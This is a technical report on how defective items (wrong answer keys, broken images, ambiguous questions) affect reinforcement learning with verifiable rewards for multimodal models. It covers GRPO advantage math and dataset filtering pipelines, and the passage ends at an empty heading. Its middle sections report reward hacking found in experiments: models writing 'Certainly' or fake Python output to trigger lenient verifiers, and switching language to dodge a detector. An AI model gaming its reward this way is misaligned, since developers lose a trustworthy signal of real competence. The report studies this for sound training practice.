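# Correctness filtering of training data for reinforcement learning on multimodal reasoning

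## How image questions are scored in training, and how a training item can be defective

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a computer program can check. The model writes a response, the program compares the final answer with a stored one, and the training algorithm makes matching responses more likely and others less likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a training recipe for open language models, introduced the term and applied the method to school mathematics and instruction following. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) brought it wide attention, reporting that training with only this kind of reward raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Developers now also use RLVR to train multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, on questions about diagrams, charts or photographs.

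The method depends on the stored answers being right and the questions making sense. Collections of image questions contain hundreds of thousands of items, many taken from schoolbooks, exams and older datasets. Some items are defective: the text may be garbled, the picture may belong to another question, or the stored answer may be wrong. Developers therefore have to decide whether to remove such items with a strict check before training, or leave them in and expect training to work despite them.

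### From one geometry item to a reward

A training item consists of an image, a question and a reference answer, or key. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe for training visual reasoning models, includes a typical example. The image shows three parallel lines crossed by a fourth, with angles labelled x, y and z. The question gives the ratio of y to z as 3:7 and asks for the size of an angle. The key is 126. The solver has to infer from the figure that y and z add up to 180 degrees, and then use the ratio to find that they are 54 and 126 degrees.

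The policy, meaning the model in training, receives the image and the question but not the key. It produces several responses to the same item, called rollouts. Suppose that, of eight rollouts, two reason correctly and answer 126. Three find both angles but report the smaller one, 54. Two wrongly assume the angles add up to 90 degrees and answer 63, and the last stops before giving an answer. The verifier, here a short program, looks for the final answer in an agreed place and compares it with 126. That place is usually a box, as in the standard set-up that *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes. The two rollouts that answered 126 earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0.

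Some developers also reward correct formatting. DeepSeek-R1 adds a format reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, give half a point for the right answer and half for putting it between the right markers. Neither scheme checks how the policy reached its answer, so a rollout that guesses 126 earns the same reward as one that derives it. Similarly, the verifier in *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a study of driving questions with several camera views, checks the option label and the output format, but not which images support the answer.

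The rewards then have to become a change in the model. Most work on image questions uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a close relative of it. GRPO grades on a curve. It compares each rollout only with the other rollouts for the same item, and the result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

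Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. In the example the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of every word in rollouts with a positive advantage, including any mistakes, and lowers the probability of every word in rollouts with a negative one, with limits that keep each step small. GSPO, a variant that Sarch and colleagues build on, uses the same advantage but changes how the update weighs the probabilities of words.

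If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the item. Ye and colleagues calculate that when each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts is mixed, containing both right and wrong answers, with probability $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$. With their group size of five, that probability is 94% for an item the policy gets right half the time and 23% for one it gets right one time in twenty. DeepSeek-R1 used 16 rollouts per question and DeepSeekMath used 64, which makes a mixed group more likely on hard items but takes more computation.

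### What can be wrong with an item

A reward error is either a false positive, where a wrong response earns the reward, or a false negative, where a correct response does not. The table gives an invented example of each common defect and the reward errors it causes.

| Defect | Example | Reward errors |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled or missing text | The ratio in the geometry question reads 3:1 instead of 3:7; the key is still 126 | Both: the correct solution of the printed question, 45, earns nothing, and a stray 126 earns the reward |
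| Missing or unreadable image | A sales chart comes out blank; the question asks which of four months was best | Mainly false positives: one blind guess in four succeeds |
| Image-text mismatch | The text asks for the area of a square with side 6; the picture shows a rectangle of 6 by 4; the key is 36 | Both, if the text is at fault |
| Ambiguous question | "How many people are at the table?", with four seated and a waiter standing beside them; the key is 4 | False negatives: 5 is defensible |
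| Wrong reference answer | The key to the geometry item reads 54 | Both: every 54 earns the reward and every 126 loses it |
| Right answer in the wrong format | The key is "3" and the rollout ends in "three" | False negatives |

A wrong key is the simplest defect. If the key were 54, the three rollouts that reported the smaller angle would each have earned 1, and the two correct ones 0. *Enhancing Scientific Visual Question Answering through Multimodal Reasoning and Ensemble Modeling* (2025) describes a real example, an item whose official answer is "52,3%" although the figure appears to show 3%. The item's dataset also has the last defect in the table, because some of its numbers are written as words and others as digits.

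Damage to the text or the image is harder to classify, because the item may no longer have a right answer. The classification then depends largely on what the developer wants to reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe this as a choice in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. If the reward is meant to indicate valid reasoning, they note, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is already a false positive. By that standard, every reward on the blank sales chart is a false positive. The mismatch example also depends on this choice. If the text is right and someone attached the wrong picture, 36 is the correct area and the verifier judges the answer correctly, but the policy earns its reward by ignoring the image.

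The best response to a broken item is arguably to point out that it is broken. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models do this on 3,146 flawed inputs, including 300 with a missing image and 300 with a mismatched image. Under RLVR, a response that only points out the defect earns 0 because it contains no answer that could match the key.

How often each defect occurs varies by source, but ambiguity is easy to underestimate. For the *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), three people independently answered each of 745 picture questions from primary education. The developers dropped 34 questions because no majority agreed on an answer or because at least two of the three people declined to give one, and nine because their images were corrupted or incorrect.

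A checker can also reject a correct answer because of its format, even when nothing is wrong with the item. A survey by Gupta and Joshi reports that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer (their precision is at least 0.99) but recognise only 86% to 93% of right ones on average. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Another audit gave four configurations of widely used checkers the same mathematically equivalent rewrites of the answer key, and the share they accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. It also found that one checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the key is 10,000 or larger. The survey draws mostly on text-only work, but image questions often go through the same kind of software. Removing items does little to reduce these errors. Rewriting the keys helps more. Before training, Sarch and colleagues strip units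 and currency symbols from the keys, convert numbers to decimals and reduce multiple-choice answers to a single letter.

### Validity, difficulty and correctness

Developers use "filtering" to mean three operations with different purposes. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply all three in turn, under separate names, in building *DeepVision-103K*, a dataset of school mathematics with images.

A validity filter keeps items that have one answer a program can check. It rejects "Prove that x equals z", however clear the figure, because the verifier would have no answer to compare. A difficulty filter uses the pass rate, the share of a model's rollouts on the item that match the key, and keeps items in a middle band where a group of rollouts is likely to contain both right and wrong answers. The pass rate depends on both the item and the model, so an item can be too hard for one model and too easy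 for another. The correctness check tests whether the item itself is sound, meaning that its text is complete, its picture is the right one, and its key is correct.

The geometry item with 54 as its key shows why checking validity and difficulty cannot replace checking correctness. The item is valid because it has a single numerical answer, and its difficulty looks ideal because three of eight rollouts match the key. But the key is wrong, and only a person or model that solves the problem will notice. Conversely, the difficulty filter discards a sound but very hard item if its pass rate is zero.

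In a given study, "filtered" may mean any mixture of these. In Vero, a large model (Qwen3-VL-235B) screens each question for relevance to the image, ambiguity, language, verifiability and numeric precision. None of these five criteria covers whether the answer key is correct. To check the keys, Sarch and colleagues looked through about 50 examples from each candidate dataset and required an error rate below 5%. That threshold can leave several thousand wrong keys in a collection of 600,000. Sun and colleagues have a model check the key of every item that reaches the last stage. A result about one of these procedures can't be assumed to hold for the other.

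A correctness check by a stronger model is also easy to confuse with a reward model, since both use a second neural network as a judge. The checker evaluates each item once, before training, to decide whether to keep it. A reward model scores every response during training. In *DeepSeekMath*, it scored 64 responses to each question, from a pool of about 144,000 questions. The policy can learn to exploit a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as its reason for avoiding neural reward models on reasoning tasks, and Gupta and Joshi cite model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. The policy cannot learn to exploit the one-time checker, because the checker never receives the policy's responses. But if the checker misses a wrong answer key, training will reward the same wrong answer each time the item comes up.

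### The benchmarks

Whether a filter was worth applying shows, if at all, in test scores after training. Eight test sets recur in this literature.

- WeMath, from *We-Math* (2024), has 6,500 visual mathematics problems sorted under 67 knowledge concepts.
- MathVision collects 3,040 problems with pictures from 19 real competitions, as *MathGLM-Vision* (2024) describes it.
- *MathVerse* (2024) takes 2,612 diagram problems and presents each in six versions, with differing amounts of information in text and diagram.
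- *LogicVista* (2024) tests logical reasoning about images with 448 tasks in five categories.
- MMMU, by Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *MMMU*, covers 30 college subjects with 11,500 questions. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) is a harder revision, made after its developers found that text-only models could answer some of the questions without the image.
- ScreenSpot, from *SeeClick* (2024), pairs more than 1,200 instructions with screenshots. *GUI-Libra* (2026) counts a task as solved if the model's click lands inside the target box.
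- Geometry3K, from *Inter-GPS* (2021), contains 3,002 high-school geometry problems and serves for training as well as testing.
- MATH-500 has no images. It consists of 500 competition problems that *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) held out at random from a larger set.

Test sets also have defects. According to *GUI-Actor* (2025), the second version of ScreenSpot corrects annotation errors and ambiguous instructions. A difference of a point or less between two training runs can therefore come partly from the test's answer key.

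### Why the need for a strict check is in dispute

The dispute is over whether removing wrong keys is worth the expense. A strict check means sending every image, question and key to a strong model, which takes 600,000 calls for a collection the size of Vero's. It also discards good items, because the checker may be wrong when its solution disagrees with the key. This is most likely on hard problems, which developers often want to keep. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the expense, a possible bias from the checking model and the loss of "a small portion of valid but hard samples".

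Text-only experiments raise a second doubt about whether a few per cent of bad keys does any harm. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one mathematics model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points when it was trained with random rewards, against 29.1 with true rewards. Bad keys differ from random rewards, though, because with a bad key the same answer is rewarded every time. The effect on the update therefore depends on how often the policy already gives that answer.

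## Theory: how a defective item changes the training update

The effect of a wrong key on a training step depends on how many of the sampled rollouts match it. Suppose the geometry item's correct answer, 126, was stored as 216 because a typist swapped two digits. An angle between two crossing lines can't be that large. Of the eight rollouts, two answer 126, three answer 54, two answer 63, and one stops early. None matches 216, so every advantage is zero, and the two correct rollouts are neither reinforced nor penalized. The item uses the compute of eight responses without changing the model.

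Groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and which therefore add nothing to the update, are common even when the answer keys are correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used measured pass rates for the 215,608 mathematics problems in Big-Math to calculate that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong. An answer key that the model can never match adds more of these groups, and the computation spent on them is wasted.

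Now suppose the stored answer is 162, and the last rollout reaches 162 through an arithmetic slip. One reward is 1 and seven are 0. The matching rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38, so the update makes the two correct rollouts less likely. If the stored answer is 54 instead, and four of the eight rollouts report the smaller angle, each match gets +1 and every other rollout gets −1. The penalty on each correct rollout is then more than twice as large as when the stored answer was 162.

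| Rollouts matching the wrong key (of 8) | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each other rollout | Weight of the whole update | Weight without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the row for seven matches, the policy gives the wrong answer in all but one rollout. If that remaining rollout is correct, its advantage is −2.65.

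Dividing by the standard deviation makes the lone hit's advantage so large. Without that step, the lone hit would get 0.875 and each hit in a group with four would get 0.5, a ratio of 1.75 instead of 2.65. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes the more general point that the division amplifies noise when errors in the reward are large compared with the true differences between responses. A group whose only success is an accident is an extreme case.

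Rare matches don't necessarily do the most harm. Bay and Yearick prove that the update from a group of $G$ rollouts with $k$ matches is the difference between the average direction of the matching rollouts and that of the rest, multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. (A rollout's direction is the change in the model's parameters that would make it more likely.) By this measure, a single match in a group of eight moves the model about two thirds as strongly as an even split, compared with 44% if the rewards were not divided by their standard deviation. The single match's direction is also less reliable because it comes from one response, with all its accidents of wording and length. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows formally that the signal-to-noise ratio of a GRPO update improves with the number of successes in the group.

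### The expected reward, and J

To see what errors do on average, over many groups, start from the rates at which the verifier errs. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward that the response actually earns. Write $\mathrm{FP}$ for the rate of false positives among wrong responses and $\mathrm{FN}$ for the rate of false negatives among right ones. A right response then earns $1-\mathrm{FN}$ on average and a wrong one earns $\mathrm{FP}$. One line covers both cases:

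$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \mathrm{FP} + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $\mathrm{FP}$ but keeps $J$, the gap between the average rewards of correct and incorrect responses. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, correct responses receive 0.8 on average and incorrect ones 0.1, so $J$ is 0.7. $J$ is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that flips a coin. If $J$ is negative, incorrect responses receive more reward on average than correct ones.

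Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, turn this into a law of motion for training. They sort the responses to one question into a few recurring ways of solving it, some right and some wrong, and follow $p$, the probability that the policy picks a wrong one. In the simplest case, with one right way and one wrong way, $p$ changes at the rate

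$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone sets the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero the policy drifts without improving, and below zero wrong answers take over. As long as $J$ is positive, noise slows the policy down but does not change where it ends up, hence the paper's title.

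The law assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is right, occur independently in each rollout, and affect all wrong answers alike. It also assumes large groups, small steps, and a policy that sometimes produces the right answer, since this kind of training cannot strengthen a solution that never appears.

To test it, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems, randomly flipping the verdicts of the test programs. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After two passes through the data, accuracy was 20.8% with clean rewards, 18.6% with a $J$ of 0.7, 13.4% with a $J$ of 0, and 0.16% with a $J$ of −0.1. The boundary appears at zero, as the law predicts. The claim about the endpoint is less certain, because no noisy run caught up with the clean one in the time allowed. Rad and colleagues take no position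 on what longer training would do.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, argues that random flips should harm training even less than $J$ suggests. GRPO's advantages don't change when all rewards are shifted or multiplied by a positive constant, and Adam, the usual optimizer, ignores the overall size of the gradient. But flips shift and scale only the average rewards, since those a group actually receives are still zeros and ones. If half the answers are right and 10% of verdicts flip, the standard deviation stays at 0.5 while the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so the difference in advantage also shrinks by a fifth. Adam may offset part of this loss. Hou's two runs with 10% flips kept 91% and 106% of the clean gain, a spread too wide to settle the question. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which tries to undo the shrinkage,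 also has to account for the extra factor from the standard deviation.

### Why false positives usually cost more

Two verifiers with the same $J$ may not train a model equally well. At a $J$ of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model reached 16.0% when all the verifier's errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives.

The standard deviation in the law explains the difference. If the policy gets a question right one time in eight, then with 70% false positives about five of the seven wrong rollouts are rewarded along with the right one, which barely stands out. With 70% false negatives, the right rollout usually earns nothing and the group produces no update, but any reward given belongs to a right answer. The gap in advantage between right and wrong answers, $J/\sigma$, is about 1.6 with false negatives and 0.7 with false positives, assuming large groups. With eight rollouts,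 groups whose rewards are all the same produce no update, which removes most of this difference, and the average update is about 1.25 times as strong under false negatives as under false positives.

For easy questions, the same formula gives the opposite order. False negatives do more harm than false positives when the policy is right more than half the time, and the two do equal harm when it is right exactly half the time. Rad and colleagues' long-run rates are consistent with this, since convergence near perfect accuracy is slower with false negatives than without them, but their experiment never came near that accuracy.

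This may be why the measurements disagree. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.4 on six benchmarks after clean GRPO training, 47.8 with 10% false negatives and 46.8 with 10% false positives. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports the opposite for two small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where false negatives did harm faster. The formula would predict that if those models already solved most of the problems. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states that its own runs do not establish that false positives are intrinsically more harmful. The claim that false positives do more harm is therefore best read as a rule for hard items, which are also the items developers most want to keep.

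### When a delay becomes a lower score

A slower run reaches the same result only if it can continue for long enough and nothing restricts how much the model changes. In practice, developers stop training after a fixed number of steps, and many add a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The penalty changes where training ends. It pulls the policy back towards its starting point while the reward pushes it away, and training settles where the two balance. Rad and colleagues show that any positive penalty gives exactly one balance point, and that for a positive $J$ it lies between the starting accuracy and 100%. When the signal is weaker, training settles at a lower accuracy. Suppose a policy starts with 20% of its answers right, and the penalty is just strong enough for clean training to level off at 80%. If a quarter of all verdicts are flipped at random, $J$ is 0.5, and by the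 same equations accuracy levels off at about 58%, however long training continues.

More rollouts may not close the gap to clean training either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* varied the number of rollouts per question and found that the gap persisted, with sharply diminishing returns. Larger groups give a steadier estimate of each advantage but do not change $J$.

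### One item with a wrong key

So far we have used $J$ to describe a verifier that errs at random. The next derivation applies $J$ to a single item with a wrong answer key. It is original to this report, though a published distinction, given below, comes close to it.

A right answer never matches a wrong key, so the false-negative rate on that item is 1. A wrong answer matches it with some probability $q$, the share of the policy's wrong answers that coincide with the stored one. Therefore

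$$J_{\text{item}} = 1 - q - 1 = -q$$

An item with a wrong key has a $J$ of at most zero. In the geometry example, no wrong rollout matches the key 216, so $q$ is 0 and the item is merely wasted. With the key 54, three of the six wrong rollouts match, so $q$ is about 0.5 and $J$ is about −0.5. Whenever the policy can reach a wrong key, $J$ is negative and training lowers accuracy on that item.

The law of motion treats all wrong answers alike, but a wrong key rewards only one of them, so the collapse is towards that answer. A key of 54 gives the algorithm a perfectly clean signal for the answer 54. Training on that item alone would move the policy towards 54 and away from every other answer, including 126 and 63, and $q$ would rise towards 1.

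The nearest published distinction is in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which calls a wrong key inactive if the policy never produces it and active if the policy sometimes does. Inactive keys waste rollouts, while active keys give positive advantages to the rollouts that match them and so train the policy toward the wrong answer. The quantity $q$ makes the distinction between inactive and active a matter of degree.

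It also shows why the share of correct rewards is a poor measure of a key's quality. Gupta and Joshi cite training in which the policy's own majority answer served as the key. At the start, only 37% of those keys were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong rollouts seldom matched a wrong key. Correctly giving a wrong answer 0 is of little use if the wrong key also gives right answers 0, so an item can teach nothing even when nine in ten of its rewards are correct.

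The answer format has a large effect on $q$. If the stored answer to an open question is a wrong number, the policy may never produce that number, so $q$ can be near zero. If a four-option multiple-choice item has the wrong letter as its key, $q$ is one third when wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options, but they rarely do. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) models the option that a policy picks after flawed reasoning as a mixture of blind guessing and systematic preference. In the paper's experiments, the quality of the wrong options affected training more than their number. If the key is the most tempting wrong option, $q$ can be far above one third.

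### A collection with some bad items

Suppose a share $s$ of the items has wrong keys, and the policy is right equally often on good and bad items. Pooled over the whole collection, the false-negative rate is $s$ and the false-positive rate is $sq$, so

$$J_{\text{set}} = 1 - s(1+q)$$

When 5% of the keys are wrong, $J$ stays between 0.90 and 0.95 for any $q$. It falls to zero only when the share of wrong keys, $s$, reaches $1/(1+q)$, which is two thirds of the collection if $q$ is 0.5 and half if $q$ is 1. This calculation suggests that a few per cent of wrong keys should slow training slightly and have no other effect, which is the theoretical case for leaving them in.

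The weak point is the pooling. GRPO compares rollouts only within an item, so no good item offsets the update from a bad one inside the group. Good items can help only if what the policy learns from them carries over. Yang and colleagues build this into a theorem. Let $\gamma$ measure how far an update on a clean item also raises the right answer on a mislabelled one, and let $G_c$ and $G_n$ be the average sizes of the advantages on clean and mislabelled items. Early in training, right answers gain ground even on the mislabelled items as long as the share of wrong keys stays below

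$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma\,G_c}{\gamma\,G_c + G_n}$$

With equal advantages and a $\gamma$ of 0.5, the threshold is one third, well below the threshold that pooling suggests. The theorem also assumes that the policy initially gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong key. A wrong key that matches the policy's most common mistake can violate that assumption.

A model-aligned wrong key is a wrong answer of the kind the policy itself tends to give. It is worse than a random wrong key because it affects the update far more often. For an item that the policy gets right half the time, if 1% of its wrong answers match the key, only about 4% of groups of eight answers contain a match. If 60% of them match, 94% of groups contain both matching and non-matching answers, and the average weight of the update is about thirty times as large as in the 1% case.

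Errors also add up across items when they follow a pattern. If whoever wrote the answer keys regularly reported the smaller of two angles, every such item strengthens the same habit, which carries over to items with correct keys. Random typing mistakes instead push the policy in unrelated directions. Systematic errors are a particular risk when a model supplied the keys, because its mistakes may resemble the policy's. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured substantial harm from wrong annotations in text-only training.

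### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

A calculation from $J$ holds only while the error rates stay constant. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Given whether a response is correct, a random error does not depend on the question or on anything else about the response. A systematic error does. For example, the verifier might reject every answer in a certain format or accept every response that contains a certain word. The policy can learn to avoid or trigger a systematic error, so its rate can change during training. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

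Egashira and colleagues tested the distinction on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the correct answer. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps and added one kind of error at a time to the verifier. They set the difficulty so that the models got about 20% of the sums right at the start and about 90% after training with a verifier without errors.

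Moderate random flips and systematic false negatives, even extreme ones, delayed learning. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then learned arithmetic.

Systematic false positives had a different effect. When the verifier accepted answers close to the true value, nearly every rollout earned the reward by about step 50. The groups then stopped contributing to the update, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with a clean verifier. Accuracy also plateaued when the verifier rewarded any response containing the word "Certainly". Gupta and Joshi report that the model got 64.3% of sums right on the first attempt in this case, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. Rewarding the word "python" reduced this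 to 0.6%.

With "Certainly", the model added the word before its usual working, whereas with "python" it wrote program code followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference using conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under the true reward, of the responses that contain the trigger. Frequent triggers led to collapse when they accompanied wrong answers and to a plateau when they accompanied right ones. Rare triggers that accompanied wrong answers disappeared before they could do harm.

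A verifier's initial error rate does not predict how training will go. Egashira and colleagues cut the range of accepted near-misses in half, keeping only those on one side of the true value. The verifier made fewer errors at first, but training went worse, apparently because the model learned from the one-sided reward to overshoot or undershoot. When an error is exploitable, $J$ can start near 1 and end near 0 as the policy shifts to responses that the verifier accepts whether or not they are right. Hou's runs include a pure case of this, in which only correct formatting was rewarded. The share of correctly formatted responses rose to 97%, but the accuracy gain was only 16% to 30% of the gain from true rewards.

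### Which class the defects of image items fall into

These experiments used text alone, so placing the defects of image items in the same classes is an inference from the definitions.

| Defect | Class of error | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled or missing text | Systematic, particular to the item | As with a wrong key: mostly waste, unless the policy's usual misreading leads to the key |
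| Missing or unreadable image | Exploitable where guesses from the text often succeed | Rewards answering without the image |
| Image-text mismatch | Exploitable if the text alone gives the key; otherwise particular to the item | Rewards ignoring the image, or wastes the item |
| Ambiguous question | Systematic false negatives | Delay if the keys follow one convention that the policy can learn; otherwise close to random noise |
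| Wrong reference answer | Systematic, particular to the item | Waste if $q$ is near 0; a pull towards the error if the key is model-aligned |
| Right answer in the wrong format | Systematic false negatives | Delay while the policy learns the accepted format |

None of the six defects is strictly random. A typo in an answer key comes closest, since it is unrelated to typos in other keys, but it produces the same wrong verdict each time the item is used. The defects most likely to become exploitable are those that reward a policy for ignoring the image, because that one habit earns reward on every such item. The comparison with "python" is limited, though, because that word earned the reward on every question, whereas ignoring the image earns it only on defective items and on sound items whose text reveals the answer. The damage should depend on how many such items the collection contains.

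The independence assumption fails first within the group. All eight rollouts are graded against the same answer key, so averaging over them evens out random reward flips but not the error from a wrong key. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between the verifier's failures on rollouts of the same question, though shared difficulty may explain part of it.

Correlation of this kind is not always a disadvantage. According to Gupta and Joshi, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* found that flipping every verdict in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping just 10% of individual verdicts cut it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Judging by $J$ alone, the group flips should have done more harm, since $J$ is 0.7 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Silent groups may explain the difference. If all eight rollouts are right and the whole group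 flips, the rewards are still equal and the group stays silent. If each verdict flips with a probability of 10%, the group becomes mixed 57% of the time, and right answers receive advantages determined only by chance. A random wrong key on an easy item resembles the whole-group case, because the policy answers correctly all eight times, receives no reward, and does not change.

Errors can also be correlated across items, but this correlation has no such benefit. Answer keys from the same textbook series, annotator or labelling model can share a mistake. Each wrong key then looks like an isolated error, but together they reward a rule that the policy can learn.

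## Curation records: what pass rates and stronger-model checks catch

A wrong answer key does the most harm when the policy sometimes gives the same wrong answer. Judging a filter therefore requires knowing both how many items it discards and how often the policy would have matched the wrong keys. The DeepVision-103K record is useful here because it gives the number of items left after each filtering stage.

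### The DeepVision pipeline

Sun and colleagues began with 3.3 million items from two open collections of school problems. In the first stage, which tested validity, they used simple rules to remove questions containing words such as "prove" or "describe". They then used Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to count the possible answers to each remaining question and check whether the solver needed the picture. The 880,000 questions with exactly one answer and a necessary picture went on to the next stage.

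The second stage measured difficulty. MiMo-VL-7B-SFT, a version of one of the two models that Sun and colleagues later trained, answered each question eight times, producing about seven million responses. The program Math-Verify compared these with the answer keys. Sun and colleagues removed questions with no matches or eight, so the remaining pass rates ran from 1/8 to 7/8. They kept every question with one to four matches but only a sample of those with five to seven, favouring topics that were scarce among the harder questions, such as inscribed circles. This left 99,000 questions.

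In the third stage, Google's Gemini 3 Flash received the image, the question and the key, and returned one of five labels:

- the image is missing, unreadable or lacks essential information;
- the question lacks text or a value needed to solve it;
- the image and the question conflict;
- the item is sound but the reference answer is wrong;
- everything is correct.

Gemini first checked the image and text for faults, and checked the key only if it found none. Sun and colleagues removed the 22,000 items that got any of the first four labels and kept 77,000. When Gemini labeled a key wrong, it also supplied a corrected answer, but they still discarded the item to avoid adding errors through automatic edits.

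The remaining 26,000 items in DeepVision-103K are mazes, board games and other visual puzzles. They went through the rollouts but not Gemini's check, because Sun and colleagues considered the sources well formed.

### What a pass-rate band removes

A pass-rate band is meant to supply the mixed groups that GRPO needs. In *MMR1*, Leng, Wang and colleagues prove for a simpler algorithm that the guaranteed improvement from an update grows with the variance of the rewards, and they extend the result to GRPO. For a pass rate of $p$, that variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when half the rollouts match the answer key. But a wrong key can also produce an ideal pass rate, as the key of 54 did on the geometry item.

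The filter catches some defects. If the key contains a typing error, or Math-Verify cannot read its format, usually no rollout matches and the item drops out. Sun and colleagues describe items with no matches as either too hard or unverifiable. *DatBench* (2026), a project to clean up image benchmarks, gives an idea of the proportions. Its model judge examined the questions that every tested model had answered incorrectly. In one version of MathVerse, the judge found 234 of 608 such questions ambiguous, mislabelled or too low in resolution. In ChartQAPro, a set of questions about charts, it found 335 of 693. Discarding every unsolved question would therefore have removed many defective questions, and even more hard questions that the judge considered sound.

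Defective items that the model sometimes matches are another matter. If each rollout matches the key with probability $m$, independently of the others, the item stays in the band with probability

$$1-(1-m)^8-m^8$$

| Item | Chance that a rollout matches the key | Chance of staying in the band |
|---|---|---|
| Broken free-form question, key rarely hit | 2% | 15% |
| Broken question with ten options, guessed | 10% | 57% |
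| Broken question with four options, guessed | 25% | 90% |
| Wrong key that is a common mistake of the model | 40% | 98% |
| Sound, easy question | 95% | 34% |
| Sound, very easy question | 99% | 8% |

A broken four-option question is more likely to survive than a sound easy one, which can raise the share of broken questions in the collection. Only 11% of DeepVision's 880,000 valid items reached the 99,000. But a question guessed correctly 25% of the time has an 87% chance of getting one to four matches, the range that Sun and colleagues kept in full. If such questions had made up 1% of the 880,000, they would have made up nearly 8% of the 99,000. Sun and colleagues say they added the third stage because of guessing on damaged questions.

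The pass-rate band also changes which wrong answer keys remain. Suppose that, of 1,000 wrong keys, the model matches 800 only 2% of the time and the other 200 a quarter of the time. About 120 of the first group and 180 of the second survive. The filter removes 70% of the wrong keys, but the share that the model matches frequently rises from 20% to 60%. Most of the discarded keys would have produced no update in most groups, so removing them saves computation but doesn't prevent much harm. The filter works best on easy questions with wrong keys, because the model answers correctly every time and never matches the key, so the item is removed.

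Sampling more responses weakens this kind of screen. For the training described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), an early version of the developers' strongest model answered each image question 16 times, and the developers discarded a question only if all 16 answers were wrong. On a broken four-option question, at least one of 16 random guesses will match the recorded answer 99% of the time. On a free-form question where each guess has a 2% chance of matching, this happens 28% of the time. A stronger model may make fewer of the common mistakes, but it guesses no better on a question with no answer. The Qwen developers also used manual annotation, and their final set had only about 30,000 questions, including text-only ones. Before training each model, they measured pass rates again and dropped questions that model got right more than 90% of the time.

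Other projects also fit the difficulty to the particular model. *MMVistaReason* (2026) has separate reinforcement-learning subsets for its models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Leng and colleagues measure the pass rate $p$ again during training, so that items with a high $p(1-p)$ come up more often. If an item's answer key is wrong, the sampler tends to choose that item more often as the policy learns the wrong answer, because $p(1-p)$ rises from 0.09 to 0.25 as the match rate climbs from 10% to 50%.

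### Making pass rates more informative

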